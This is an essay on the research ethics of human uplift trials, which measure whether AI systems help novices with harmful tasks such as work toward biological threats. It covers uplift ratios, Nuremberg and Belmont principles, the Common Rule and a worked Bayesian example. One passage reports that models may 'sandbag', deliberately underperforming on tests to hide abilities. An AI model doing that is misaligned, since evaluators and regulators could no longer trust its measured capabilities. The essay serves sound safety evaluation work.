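# The ethics of human trials that test whether AI helps people do harm

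## The trials, and the rules for research on people

An uplift trial measures whether an AI system makes people better at the kinds of task a wrongdoer would need to carry out. In a simple version, researchers recruit eighty people with no training in biology and give them all the same laboratory problem. Half of them, chosen at random, can use only the internet, while the other half can use the internet and an AI system. When time runs out, the researchers compare the number of successes in each group. The 2025 Active Site trial had this form and took place in a working laboratory. Other trials use written or computer tasks.

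The group with the AI system is the AI arm, and the comparison group is the control arm. Researchers want to estimate harmful capability uplift, which is how much using an AI system increases a person's ability to do harm beyond what existing tools already allow. The comparison with existing tools matters because people with a search engine can already find textbooks, protocols and forum advice. If the control arm had no internet access, the estimate would include help that anyone could get without the AI system.

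The trials fall under the ethics of research on human subjects, a body of rules that developed mostly around medicine after the Second World War. These rules fit uplift trials imperfectly, because the volunteers, unlike patients in a drug trial, can't hope for a cure, and because the trials measure how well people can carry out harmful tasks.

### The uplift ratio

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, a position paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, propose a simple ratio as the main measure:

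U = (performance with AI) / (performance without AI)

Suppose 4 of the 40 people in the control arm (10%) and 10 of the 40 in the AI arm (25%) solve the problem. Then U = 25/10 = 2.5. A value of 1 would mean the AI system made no difference, and a value below 1 would mean people did worse with it.

Ratios are only partly comparable across tasks and fields, although Vaccaro and colleagues consider them comparable because they have no units. A U of 2.5 also describes a rise from 1% to 2.5%, which is 1.5 extra successes per hundred people, compared with 15 in the example above. When the measure is a quality mark, the ratio also depends on where the marking scale starts. If graders mark plans from 1 to 5 and the two averages are 2 and 4, U is 2. Numbering the same five grades from 0 to 4 changes the averages to 1 and 3 and U to 3, although the plans are the same.

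U depends on the volunteers, the wording of the task and the strength of the control arm, as well as on the AI system. In Vaccaro and colleagues' table of earlier studies, a trial that the developer Anthropic published gave a U of 2.1 for its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet on drafting plans to acquire bioweapons. A later Anthropic trial of the same model on the same kind of task gave a U of 1.5, which was not statistically significant.

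The ratio has no finite value when nobody in the control arm succeeds, because the denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat U as infinite in this case and call it a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the AI system has enabled someone to do a task they couldn't do before. They think this calls for the highest level of scrutiny. That makes sense if unaided success really is impossible, but in a small trial the absence of successes may be due to chance. If 5% of novices could do the task unaided, a control arm of twenty would still contain no successes about 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20), and the flag would be a false alarm. Trial reports should therefore also give the raw counts and the difference in percentage points, which are always finite. If nobody succeeds in either arm, the ratio is 0/0, and the task was probably too hard to show whether the AI system helps.

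Vaccaro and colleagues also want a third condition, in which the AI system does the task by itself. If the system alone does as well as people working with it, the volunteers may only have been passing on its answers. Their second ratio divides the performance of people with AI by that of people alone or the AI system alone, whichever is higher. The extra condition is informative and easy to run for written tasks, but it is rarely possible for laboratory work because a chatbot cannot do the physical steps by itself.

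### Why researchers test people as well as AI systems

Developers do most of their safety testing without volunteers of this kind. The most common tool is the static benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. AI systems now do very well on many of these, and Vaccaro and colleagues describe current systems as completing complex tasks at the level of domain experts. But even a system that outscores every biologist on a written test might be of little use to a novice, who has to know what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong, and turn the text into a working procedure. Benchmarks could also understate how much a system helps, because over a long exchange the person can report what went wrong and the system can suggest what to try next, which may add up to more help than any single answer would suggest. A test score also doesn't measure how much the same person could have done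 with a search engine.

Two other common methods do involve people. In one, experts judge what the system produces. Google, for example, asked specialists to assess its Gemini models' answers to 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In the other, red teaming, testers try to get a system to produce dangerous material. Vaccaro and colleagues object that red-teaming exercises end as soon as the harmful text appears, so they don't show whether anyone could use it, and that they rarely include a baseline of what a motivated person could do without the system.

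The developers' own safety commitments depend on that baseline. OpenAI, for instance, committed to tracking whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the novice would have managed without the model. A trial with a control arm is the most direct way to measure that difference, while benchmarks and red teaming can at best support a guess about it.

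### Where the rules come from

The oldest of the modern codes for research on people came out of a trial at Nuremberg in 1947, where an American military tribunal tried German doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Doctors Trial*, several defendants argued that their experiments differed little from earlier American and German ones, and that no international law separated legal from illegal experiments. Leo Alexander, an American doctor working with the prosecution, submitted a memorandum with six points that defined legitimate research. The judges revised these into ten points and included them in their verdict.

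The US Department of Health and Human Services later republished the ten points as *The Nuremberg Code*. The first and longest concerns voluntary consent, but points 2 and 6 are at least as important for uplift trials. Under point 2, an experiment should produce results that benefit society and are "unprocurable by other methods or means of study". Under point 6, the risk should never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem.

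Point 2 matters here because a substitute for the trials may be on the way. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest fitting a statistical model that predicts U from a system's benchmark scores, and keeping human trials for spot checks and cases where the forecast passes a set threshold. If that worked, many later trials would be hard to defend under the Nuremberg Code, since a cheaper method with no volunteers would yield much the same answer. But fitting the model takes measured values of U, which have to come from trials, so early trials are easier to justify under point 2 than later ones.

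The second text is the Belmont Report of 1979, written by a national commission that the US National Research Act of 1974 created. It rests on three principles (HHS, *Read the Belmont Report*). Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to. In practice, this leads to informed consent. Beneficence means doing no harm, and maximising possible benefits while minimising possible harms, which leads researchers to weigh risks against benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who receives its benefits. It leads to the fair selection of participants, so that researchers do not recruit a group simply because its members are easy to reach or manipulate.

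The commissioners set out specific steps for weighing risks. A review committee should first check that the assumptions behind the research are valid, then distinguish the nature, probability and size of each risk as clearly as it can. Researchers should limit risks to those necessary for the research objective, and the committee should consider whether the study needs human subjects at all. The commissioners also counted psychological, legal, social and economic harm alongside physical harm. This broader list suits uplift trials, because a volunteer may leave a long record of questions about pathogens or stolen passwords.

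The commissioners held that the interests of the person in the study normally carry special weight, but that other interests may sometimes be enough by themselves to justify the risks, so long as researchers protect the person's rights. Uplift trials normally rely on this exception, because volunteers get hardly any benefit from them. The commissioners also allowed researchers to withhold some information when full disclosure would spoil the result, provided that the concealment is truly necessary, no undisclosed risk is more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan to debrief participants where appropriate.

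Doctors have their own international code, the Declaration of Helsinki, which dates from 1964 and which the World Medical Association (WMA) has revised several times. The WMA (2024) says its latest revision gives more protection to vulnerable populations, makes clinical trials more transparent and strengthens commitments to fairness and equity. Most uplift trials are not medical research in the ordinary sense, so the Declaration applies to them mainly by analogy. Its emphasis on transparency still applies reasonably well to trials whose sponsors may have commercial reasons to withhold the results.

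### The Common Rule and minimal risk

In the United States, the principles have legal force through the Common Rule (45 CFR 46), the federal regulation on research with human subjects. It covers research that federal agencies conduct, support or otherwise regulate. An institutional review board (IRB), usually called a research ethics committee outside the United States, must approve a covered study before it starts unless the study falls into an exempt category. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction, and its definition of intervention includes manipulating the person's environment for research purposes. Giving an AI system to one group and withholding it from another plainly counts as intervention.

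Section 46.111 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Criteria for IRB approval of research* (2020), sets the conditions for approval. The IRB must find that the study minimises risks to subjects by using procedures that are consistent with sound research design and do not expose people to unnecessary risk. It must also find the remaining risks reasonable in relation to any benefits to the subjects and to "the importance of the knowledge that may reasonably be expected to result". Researchers must select subjects equitably, obtain informed consent and, as a rule, document it. Where appropriate, the plan must provide for safety monitoring and participants' privacy. Under the same section, the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge fall outside the IRB's responsibility.

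Under the Common Rule, a study has minimal risk if the harm or discomfort that researchers anticipate is no more likely or severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. An IRB may approve a study that exceeds minimal risk, but the classification affects the procedure. Some kinds of minimal-risk study can go through expedited review by the IRB's chair or a single experienced member. In a riskier study, researchers must tell volunteers before they agree to take part whether compensation or medical treatment is available if they are hurt.

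Answering biology questions at a computer for an afternoon is probably minimal risk for most adults. It is harder to say whether a novice's first weeks of working with live cultures and laboratory chemicals are also minimal risk. Technicians encounter these materials in their daily lives but novices don't, and the definition of minimal risk doesn't specify whose daily life is the standard.

AI researchers came to these rules rather late. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, looked at papers from two large AI conferences between 2021 and 2023. Of those that collected original data from people, only about 26% reported independent ethical review and 17.5% reported obtaining consent. A language model classified the papers, and a paper may leave out a review that took place, so the figures measure reporting more than conduct. McKee, who works at Google DeepMind, also warns that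 companies may ask participants to sign confidentiality agreements, and that dense legal wording can frighten people out of reporting a real risk even when the agreement allows it. For this reason, he adds accountability to the three Belmont principles.

### Three tests for an uplift trial

One can draw three tests from these texts. Under the first, minimised risk, a trial fails if researchers could reach the same answer while exposing people to less danger, for instance by using a harmless organism or closer supervision. The second, scientific validity, requires a design that can answer the question. The third, justification by knowledge gained, requires that what the trial would teach justify the remaining risk. A trial must pass all three, and it also needs informed consent and fair recruitment.

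Section 46.111 covers validity only indirectly, through its wording on sound research design and on the knowledge an IRB may reasonably expect from a study. Validity deserves a separate test because the other two depend on it. If a trial is too small to tell real help from chance, or its control group has worse tools than any real wrongdoer would have, it will produce little knowledge, and even a slight risk to volunteers is hard to justify.

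Under the Belmont Report, minimising risk means reducing it to what the research objective makes necessary, not choosing the safest possible study. Replacing a laboratory task with a quiz lowers the risk, but if the objective was to learn what people can do with their hands, the quiz would not meet it.

### Realism against safety

In uplift trials, a task that more closely resembles real misuse reveals more about real misuse but may also make the study more dangerous. This conflict is peculiar to this kind of research. Most medical trials study a condition that participants have or might get, and success is welcome, whereas success in a perfectly realistic uplift trial would be a catastrophe or a large step towards one.

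Volunteers could answer questions about growing viruses, write a plan for growing one, grow harmless cells at a bench, or work with an actual pathogen. Writing a plan tests organisation and judgement, which the questions do not. At the bench, volunteers must also deal with contamination, their own clumsiness and equipment that does not work as described. Only work with the pathogen would show how people cope with containment and the fear of infecting themselves. The hazards increase in the same order. Besides the danger from the materials, a volunteer who succeeds keeps the skill, and the notes and chat logs may contain instructions that work.

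Researchers rely on proxy tasks, which are safe but require skills similar to those needed for the dangerous tasks they stand in for. Vaccaro and colleagues regard proxies as unavoidable and try to make the choice of proxy less arbitrary. They describe each task with eighteen numbers covering its mental demands, the fields of knowledge involved, the resources needed and the risks. A formula uses these numbers to score how similar two tasks are, and a curve converts the score into a probability that uplift on the proxy predicts uplift on the dangerous task.

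In the worked example, the proxy task is to design a protocol for synthesising a benign protein from mail-order materials, and the target task is to draw up a plan for acquiring biological materials that have both peaceful and harmful uses. On a scale of 0 to 1, the two tasks differ by at most 0.2 on each of the fourteen features that concern thinking, knowledge and resources. They differ by 0.4 to 0.6 on the four risk features, which include how reversible the outcome is and how far it could scale up. A good proxy should fit this pattern, requiring similar skills to the target but being much less dangerous. The example yields a similarity of 0.78 and a probability of 0.88 that the proxy is valid.

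Those last two figures should not count as evidence, because Vaccaro and colleagues state that they assumed the curve's parameters for illustration and that the scheme still needs empirical validation. The formula also needs repair. If one task scores 0.1 on every feature and another scores 0.9 on every feature, the formula gives them the same similarity as two identical tasks that score 0.9 throughout. Vaccaro and colleagues also give inconsistent thresholds for a valid proxy. In the main text, they suggest that the proxy should explain more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks, but in the appendix they accept a correlation of 0.25, which explains about 6%.

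Better mathematics would not solve a deeper problem with proxies. To check that a proxy predicts the target, researchers have to measure uplift on both, and for the targets that matter most, no IRB should approve measuring it on the target. Researchers can check proxies against other safe tasks, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend doing first, but they would still have to extrapolate from the most realistic safe task to the dangerous one. That extrapolation may be large, because the skill a task requires cannot always be separated from its danger. Getting hold of a controlled material without attracting notice is a large part of what a real attacker has to do, and a proxy that uses freely available materials removes that part along with the hazard.

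## When knowledge can justify putting people at risk

Informed consent can't make a useless study worth doing. A volunteer may fully understand the consent form and agree to ten days of work with laboratory chemicals, but if the study's design cannot answer the research question, she takes the risk for nothing. *What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?* (2000), by Emanuel, Wendler and Grady, three bioethicists at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), therefore treats consent as one of seven requirements.

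They drew the seven requirements from the older codes, which they thought had gaps because many were written in response to particular scandals. The Nuremberg Code, for instance, does not cover independent review or the fair selection of participants. The middle column of the table below summarises each requirement. The right-hand column applies it to uplift trials, which they did not discuss.

| Requirement | In clinical research | In an uplift trial |
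|---|---|---|
| Social or scientific value | The study could improve health or yield important knowledge, and others will learn the results | The result could help someone decide how to release, restrict or guard against an AI system |
| Scientific validity | Sound methods, enough participants and a feasible plan | A task, control arm and sample size that can reveal uplift |
| Fair subject selection | Scientific aims determine who takes part, rather than convenience or vulnerability | Volunteers resemble the people whose misuse is the concern |
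| Favourable risk-benefit ratio | Risks are as low as possible and in proportion to the benefits | Nearly all the benefit goes to society |
| Independent review | People unaffiliated with the study can approve, change or stop it | Reviewers have no ties to the AI developer |
| Informed consent | Participants understand the study and choose freely | Volunteers know who will use the results and for what |
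| Respect for participants | They can withdraw, keep their privacy, receive care and learn the findings | Researchers protect chat logs and report findings without dangerous detail |

Emanuel and colleagues allow some flexibility about independent review and consent, because these are procedures and other procedures can occasionally serve the same purpose. For example, doctors may test an emergency treatment on unconscious patients, who cannot consent. This exception doesn't apply to uplift trials, because researchers can recruit competent adults who have plenty of time to decide.

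Balancing risk and benefit is the hardest requirement for an uplift trial to meet, and ethicists have developed two rival methods for judging that balance.

### Component analysis and the net-risks test

Both methods come from medicine, where a single trial often mixes treatment with procedures that serve only the research. A trial of a cancer drug might include a biopsy that the patients don't need. If a committee weighs the trial as a whole, the drug's benefits can hide the biopsy's risks. *The Merits of Procedure-Level Risk-Benefit Assessment*, an article for review boards, argues that conventional review misses some risks that aren't offset by benefits, and that judging each procedure separately would catch more of them.

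Charles Weijer and Paul Miller developed component analysis for this purpose. Weijer (2004) explains in *The ethical analysis of risk in intensive care unit research* that the committee first sorts a study's procedures into two classes. Procedures are therapeutic if there is evidence that they may help the participant. These must satisfy clinical equipoise, meaning that expert practitioners honestly disagree about which treatment is better. Nontherapeutic procedures, such as extra blood tests, serve only to answer the research question. The committee checks that their risks are as low as sound design allows and reasonable in relation to the knowledge the study should yield. For people who cannot consent, nontherapeutic risk may be at most slightly above minimal. The study is acceptable only if both classes of procedures meet their requirements.

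David Wendler and Franklin Miller (a different Miller) thought the sorting was a mistake. In *Assessing research risks systematically* (2007), they point out that a brain scan done purely for research sometimes reveals a treatable tumour, so it is unclear which class the scan belongs to. They also thought two standards led to arbitrary verdicts. In an example from Wendler's slides for an NIH course, researchers compare a new, expensive treatment with an older, cheaper one, and also perform one lumbar puncture (a needle into the lower spine) for research. Under component analysis, a committee could probably accept the puncture but would have to reject the older treatment if it caused slightly more nausea.

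Their alternative, the net-risks test, applies one standard to every procedure. The committee first makes sure that all risks are as low as sound design permits. Then it takes three steps:

1. It compares each procedure with the alternatives open to the participant, including doing nothing. If an alternative would be better for the participant, the procedure poses a net risk.
2. It checks that each net risk is not excessive and that the knowledge gained by including the procedure justifies it.
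3. It adds up the net risks, because several minor procedures may together be too much.

Weijer and Paul Miller replied in *Refuting the Net Risks Test* (2007) that this method meets none of their five criteria for a workable alternative. Three of the criteria are that a method should protect participants, let research proceed and supply consistent standards. The other two concern how doctors may offer a trial to their own patients and how to handle studies that mix different kinds of intervention.

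Most of this dispute doesn't matter for uplift trials, because nobody in them is a patient. Under component analysis, every procedure is nontherapeutic. Under the net-risks test, every risk is a net risk, because the volunteer's alternative is to stay at home. Either way, the risks must be minimised and justified by the knowledge gained. The main practical difference is that the net-risks test explicitly adds up the risks, which is useful for laboratory trials that last weeks.

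In *The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees*, Bernabe, van Thiel and colleagues (2012) criticise both methods for failing to separate four tasks: describing the risks and benefits, evaluating them, finding ways to improve them, and making the final decision. They would leave the description largely to the sponsor, who has the expertise, while the committee makes its own evaluation and decides. This division suits uplift trials, but an AI developer knows the most about its system and may also gain the most from a reassuring estimate.

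Bernabe and colleagues make the same complaint about a later, seven-step version of the net-risks test by Annette Rid and Wendler. In that version, the committee starts by checking the study's methods and social value and looking for ways to increase the knowledge gained. Bernabe and colleagues think improvements should wait until someone has assessed the risks and benefits. Rid and Wendler's order still seems better for uplift trials, because if a study would teach nobody anything, the committee can reject it without assessing the risks to volunteers.

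### Why the volunteer's own benefit counts for so little

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* describes one way to reduce the conflict between participants' interests and society's. Doctors could limit research to the medical setting and offer experimental treatments to patients who want to try them, so that each patient takes part in the hope of getting better. This can't work for uplift trials because they don't treat anyone.

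Volunteers may still gain something from the study, most obviously payment, but Emanuel and colleagues refuse to count payment as a benefit when a committee weighs risks. If payment counted, a sponsor could make even the riskiest study acceptable by paying more.

Training is a better candidate for a benefit to participants. Someone who spends several weeks learning to grow cells gains a skill from the study itself, and employers might value it. Emanuel and colleagues would exclude this too, because they count only health-related benefits. That rule is arguably too narrow outside medicine, but relaxing it would do little to justify the risks. Researchers normally try to enhance the benefits to participants, but in an uplift trial of novices they can't do this by teaching them, because well-taught volunteers would no longer be novices. The skill also contributes to the trial's hazards.

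Finally, as members of the public, volunteers would share in any protection the research brought about, but they would get the same protection if someone else volunteered instead.

The justification therefore rests almost entirely on social value, the worth to society of the knowledge a study is expected to produce. Emanuel and colleagues use Weijer's term "risk-knowledge calculus" for weighing risks against this knowledge, and they admit that no settled framework exists for it. Weighing a patient's risk of nausea against the same patient's chance of recovery is a familiar kind of choice, but here one person bears the risk and others get the benefit. Emanuel and colleagues compare this to deciding whether pollution that harms some people is worth the jobs and tax revenue it brings to others. Committees have to make such judgements anyway, and breaking them into smaller parts makes them less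 dependent on a general impression.

### From the question to the remaining risk

The committee can start with whether the question is important, which depends on how much better people could act with the answer than without it. A developer might use the result to choose safeguards, for instance, or a government might use it to decide whether to restrict access. A serious danger does not by itself make the question important. A study of one small step towards a pandemic that would kill millions could still have little social value if nobody could act on the result.

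The answer to the trial's question must also be unknown. Emanuel and colleagues see no value in research that substantially overlaps with proven results, and they require trials that compare treatments to have an honest null hypothesis. In medicine, this requirement also protects patients from a treatment that experts already know to be worse. Volunteers in the control arm of an uplift trial lose nothing important by working without the AI system, so only the concern about wasted research applies to these trials. A trial of a new AI system may well address a new question, but after several similar trials of similar systems, the sponsor should explain what another one would add.

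Emanuel and colleagues discuss a case from around 1990 in which researchers asked the wrong question. The researchers compared a new class of drugs for chemotherapy-induced nausea with placebos. Effective treatments already existed, although they had significant side effects, so doctors needed to know whether the new drugs were better than those treatments, and learning that they were better than nothing had no value. An uplift trial would make the same mistake if it denied its control arm the internet, which people can already use.

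According to the necessity argument, researchers may expose people to risk only if no safer method would answer the question. Safer methods include written benchmarks, other tests of the AI system alone, and expert forecasts. These can sometimes show that a laboratory trial is probably unnecessary, for example if the system gives useless answers to every question a novice would need to ask. But a high score doesn't show that the system would help a novice do harm, because the novice still has to use the answers.

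Even a low score may mislead. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models can "sandbag", or deliberately underperform on a test, and so hide abilities that appear after release. They also cite a report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, which found that specialists disagree widely about how much AI adds to biological risk. When experts disagree this much, averaging their forecasts is a poor substitute for observing novices as they attempt the task.

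A study that has passed so far may still contain unnecessary risks. The committee should go through the procedures one by one, as both component analysis and the net-risks test require. It should ask, for example, whether the study needs to store names alongside chat logs, and whether a technician could mix the corrosive solution instead of the volunteers. It should also ask whether the study needs to supply a model without safety filters, meaning one with some or all of its usual blocks on dangerous requests switched off. If researchers want to know what people can do with the public version of a system, the filters should stay on. Switching them off makes sense to learn what someone could do after getting around them, or with a stolen copy.

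Rid, Emanuel and Wendler argue in *Evaluating the Risks of Clinical Research* that review boards usually judge risks by intuition, which ignores relevant data. Boards reviewing uplift trials could partly avoid this problem by using teaching laboratories' records of burns, cuts and spills among beginners to estimate the risk of accidents.

According to Wendler and Miller, regulators have reached no consensus on whether there should be a limit to the research risks that competent adults can consent to. The US regulations set no limit, while the Nuremberg Code rules out experiments where there is prior reason to expect death or disabling injury. Wendler and Miller leave the question open. They are reluctant to forbid all seriously risky research, because society lets adults take serious risks for others as firefighters and soldiers, but they also think that permitting it could lead to serious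 abuses.

Most uplift trials don't need to settle how much risk knowledge can justify, because proxy tasks should keep the risk far below any plausible limit. A trial with a dangerous pathogen would need to settle this. Consent also wouldn't cover all of its risks, since volunteers can consent to risks to themselves but not to risks to other people, such as the chance of infecting their families.

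### The comparison with deliberate-infection studies

The closest medical precedent is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately expose healthy volunteers to a disease under controlled conditions, often to test a vaccine or to learn how an infection develops. Researchers have done this with malaria, influenza and cholera, and in 2021 British researchers did it with the virus that causes COVID-19. The volunteers mostly have little to gain medically, so the study's value to society has to justify the risk. Researchers reduce that risk by recruiting young adults, choosing infections that are treatable or usually mild, and monitoring the volunteers closely.

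These studies show that committees can approve deliberately exposing people to risk mainly to gain knowledge. If it can be right to give someone malaria to test a vaccine, then a lack of personal benefit isn't enough to rule out having someone grow harmless cells for a few weeks.

The comparison also fails because researchers in a deliberate-infection study learn from the infection itself, so they cannot remove it. In an uplift trial, injuries are accidents, and researchers learn nothing about the AI system from them. Researchers can therefore keep reducing physical risks as long as the task still requires the same skills. This gives them less excuse for the risk that remains.

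Deliberate-infection studies also usually involve the disease of interest or a weakened form of it. If a vaccine prevents malaria in volunteers deliberately exposed to it, that is fairly direct evidence that it would prevent malaria elsewhere, although natural infections and other populations may differ. An uplift trial with harmless cells gives much weaker evidence about a real attack, so its social value is less certain, and a committee shouldn't assume it is as high as a vaccine trial's.

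Doctors can usually treat the infection and send the volunteer home once it has cleared, but no treatment can remove any dangerous skill that volunteers learn in an uplift trial. The published result may also be an information hazard, because it could show wrongdoers which AI system is worth using. The precedent therefore supports exposing consenting adults to some risk, but it doesn't show that uplift trials are safe for everyone else.

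### An invented case with two designs

Suppose a government agency is deciding whether to restrict a new AI system. It wants to know whether the system substantially helps novices with the practical work of growing cells. Researchers propose two trial designs, each with an AI arm and a control arm.

In the written design, 200 volunteers spend an afternoon at a computer writing a plan for growing harmless cells. In the laboratory design, 60 volunteers try to grow the cells over ten sessions each. The researchers estimate one injury that needs medical treatment per 2,000 sessions, so they expect 0.3 injuries over the 600 laboratory sessions.

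The committee first asks what causes the injuries and learns that most come from broken glass and from freezing the cells in liquid nitrogen for storage. The agency's question is about growing cells, not storing them, so the researchers drop the freezing step and switch to plastic containers. The estimate falls to one injury per 6,000 sessions, or 0.1 injuries in the whole study. Each volunteer now has a 1 in 600 chance of injury over the ten sessions.

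The written design is still much safer. To see whether it would be enough, suppose the agency thinks there is a 30% chance that the system gives substantial practical help, and that it would impose restrictions if that chance rose above 50%. If the system does help, each design has an 80% chance of giving a positive result. If it doesn't, the laboratory design gives a false positive 10% of the time. The written design does so 60% of the time, because a system can easily improve what people write without improving what they do at the bench.

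Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the agency's new estimate after a positive written result:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.24 / 0.66 = 36%

The same calculation gives the other figures:

| | Written design | Laboratory design |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate after a positive result | 36% | 77% |
| Estimate after a negative result | 18% | 9% |
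| Expected injuries | close to 0 | 0.1 |

No result from the written design could move the agency across its 50% threshold. That design is safer, but it would take up 200 people's afternoons without helping the agency make this decision. The laboratory design can change the decision, and its remaining risk seems small enough to accept for that purpose. The riskier study is therefore permissible under the necessity argument.

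Small changes to the case can reverse the verdict. Suppose volunteers could diagnose photographs of failed cell cultures at a computer, and this distinguished real help from apparent help as well as laboratory work did. The laboratory design would then expose people to unnecessary risk. Or suppose the agency would act at 35%. A positive written result would then be enough to trigger restrictions, but the overall chance of restricting a system that gives no substantial help would be 42%, compared with 7% for the laboratory design. The argument for laboratory work would then rest mainly on avoiding needless restrictions, and the committee would have to consider how much harm those restrictions do.

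The numbers are invented, and in a real case the committee would have to guess some of them. Even guesses can be useful, though. Bernabe and colleagues defend numerical scoring because it shows where evaluators disagree. If one member thinks the written design would produce false positives 60% of the time and another thinks 15%, they know to discuss that estimate.

### Objections

Some people would reject the argument because a company might keep the results to itself. Emanuel and colleagues would agree that this matters. They hold that only knowledge that society gains can justify the risk, and that society gains it only if researchers share their results, whether positive or negative. Secrecy is a problem in this field. Of the nine entries in Vaccaro and colleagues' table of earlier studies, only one is marked as having available data, and four don't give the sample size.

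Researchers can share results without publishing everything. Emanuel and colleagues accept routes other than peer-reviewed journals, and a company could publish its design and success counts while giving the dangerous details only to a government institute. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that such institutes keep secure registers in which researchers record their plans before collecting data, which would make it harder to hide an alarming result. A wholly private trial might still do some good if the company improved its safeguards, but outsiders couldn't check whether it had. Committees should make some form of sharing a condition of approval.

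A related complaint is that the company profits while the volunteers bear the risk, but profit alone can't make a trial unethical, or most drug trials would be unethical too. McKee warns that tasks which serve a company's goals may not be in the participants' best interests. The committee should leave the company's gain out when it weighs a trial's benefits against its risks. A trial whose main use would be to support an advertisement that the system is safe has little social value, and the committee should reject it. McKee also notes that many people may not want to support the development of new AI systems, which is a good reason to tell volunteers who is paying for the study and how the sponsor will use it.

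The finding may also not change any decision. Medical researchers may study basic biology without any immediate use in mind, and Emanuel and colleagues count such knowledge as valuable. This justification is weaker for uplift trials, because their results go out of date quickly. Vaccaro and colleagues observe that leading models advance from week to week while large trials take months, so a result may describe a system that hardly anyone still uses. The result could still help to forecast the effects of later systems. If it wouldn't, the sponsor should say before the trial which results would lead to which actions. A sponsor that can't name any result that would change its plans has not shown that its trial is worth the risk.

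A more fundamental objection is that the danger is speculative, since nobody knows whether AI systems will enable novices to cause a catastrophe. This objection conflates two uncertainties. The first is whether the system helps people with a task, which is a reason to run a trial because a trial can reduce that uncertainty. The second is whether anyone would try to use the system for harm, and whether they would succeed at the steps the trial left out, which the trial can't show.

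The objection does work against one way of defending risky trials. If a sponsor multiplies a tiny probability by millions of deaths, the product will outweigh almost any injury to sixty volunteers, and weighing risk against knowledge no longer limits what volunteers can be exposed to. The necessity argument and an upper limit on risk are most useful here, because neither weakens as the imagined catastrophe grows. The value of the trial also depends on how likely the uplift is. If the agency in the invented case had started at 5% instead of 30%, a positive laboratory result would have raised its estimate only to 30%, still below its threshold. An agency worried about a catastrophe might reasonably set a much lower threshold, but it should do so before it sees the result.

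The opposite complaint is that ethicists worry too much about the volunteers. Declining to run a trial also leaves people at risk, and there are far more of them. A committee can identify the sixty volunteers but not the people who might die because nobody discovered what an AI system made possible. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about statistics, arguing that missing a dangerous system is worse than a false alarm.

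This is a good reason not to assume that refusing a trial is safe. A committee that rejects a well-designed trial over a trivial risk may do real damage. However, the public is worse off without the trial only if someone would have acted on the result, and there may be other ways to protect people. A developer could restrict the system as a precaution without testing anyone, but legitimate biologists would then lose a useful tool, and that loss should be weighed too. The complaint also doesn't release researchers from their duties to the people they recruit. Even when a trial is urgent, the researchers would be the ones exposing volunteers to danger, and urgency doesn't justify leaving in a hazard that they could remove without losing the answer.

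## Who reviews these trials, and who weighs the danger to outsiders

US law does not require an ethics committee to review every uplift trial. In many states, a company that pays for its own trial can run it without any outside review. The federal rules also have committees focus on the volunteers, although much of the danger from an uplift trial falls on people who never took part.

### Which trials the Common Rule covers

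Whether the Common Rule covers a trial depends mainly on who funds it. It applies when a university runs an uplift trial on a federal grant, even if the volunteers are abroad. Unless the study is exempt, the university must certify to the funding agency that an IRB has approved it. Under HHS's text of the rule, the board needs at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. The board may invite a specialist in biosecurity or computer security to help, but the specialist can't vote.

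A developer that funds its own trials is normally outside the rule. Drug companies also fund their own trials, but they need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a drug, and the FDA has its own regulations on human subjects. No federal agency has to approve a general-purpose AI system before its release, so the government has no similar way to regulate a developer's trials.

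Boards review some private trials even when the law doesn't require it. Many universities send all their research on people to an institutional review board (IRB), whoever pays for it, so a trial that a developer runs with a university will usually be reviewed. A developer working alone can hire an independent commercial board. Voluntary review is much better than none, but the company chooses the board and can try another if it dislikes the decision.

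The Common Rule leaves in force any state or local law that gives people more protection. Maryland, for example, requires all human-subjects research in the state to follow the federal regulations, whoever funds it. California, where several of the largest AI developers are based, has a narrower statute on medical experiments. It defines these by procedures such as giving a drug or cutting tissue, which uplift trials don't involve.

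A government's own trial may also fall outside the rule. The rule does not treat authorised operational activities as research if they support intelligence, homeland security, defence or other national security missions, and each agency decides which activities qualify. An agency that tested an AI system on volunteers before deciding whether to restrict it might rely on this provision, though the volunteers would face the same risks as in a trial the rule covered.

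### Whether a company's test counts as research

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge. A company could argue that a test before release doesn't meet this definition because its only purpose is to find out whether one product needs stronger safeguards.

*The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024) gives some support for this. It reports on a workshop held by the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the HHS office that oversees the rule. Iris Jenkins, who directs research integrity at Virginia Tech, explained there that an activity can involve human subjects without being research. The report gives the example of an evaluation of a specific activity that will not yield generalizable knowledge.

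But the argument is weak for most uplift trials. The definition of research expressly includes testing and evaluation. Jenkins also classed as research a study in which people eat one meal in front of the television and another without it, whether or not anyone publishes the results. An uplift trial makes a similar comparison, and the people who run it usually want to learn something about novices and AI systems that applies beyond the eighty participants. If a company uses the result to predict what its next model will do, or cites it in a public debate about AI risk, it is treating the result as generalizable. There would be a better case for excluding a quick check that one product's filters work as designed.

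Calling the trial a product test also fits badly with the ethical case for running it, which rests on social value. A sponsor can hold both positions if the result will inform only a single release decision, but then the sponsor can't claim that the trial advances the wider understanding of AI risk.

Whether a trial is called research or product testing makes little legal difference for a privately funded developer in California, because the Common Rule wouldn't apply either way. The distinction does matter in Maryland, at a university that reviews all research on people, and at any company whose own policy covers research but not product testing.

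### The exemption for short, harmless tasks

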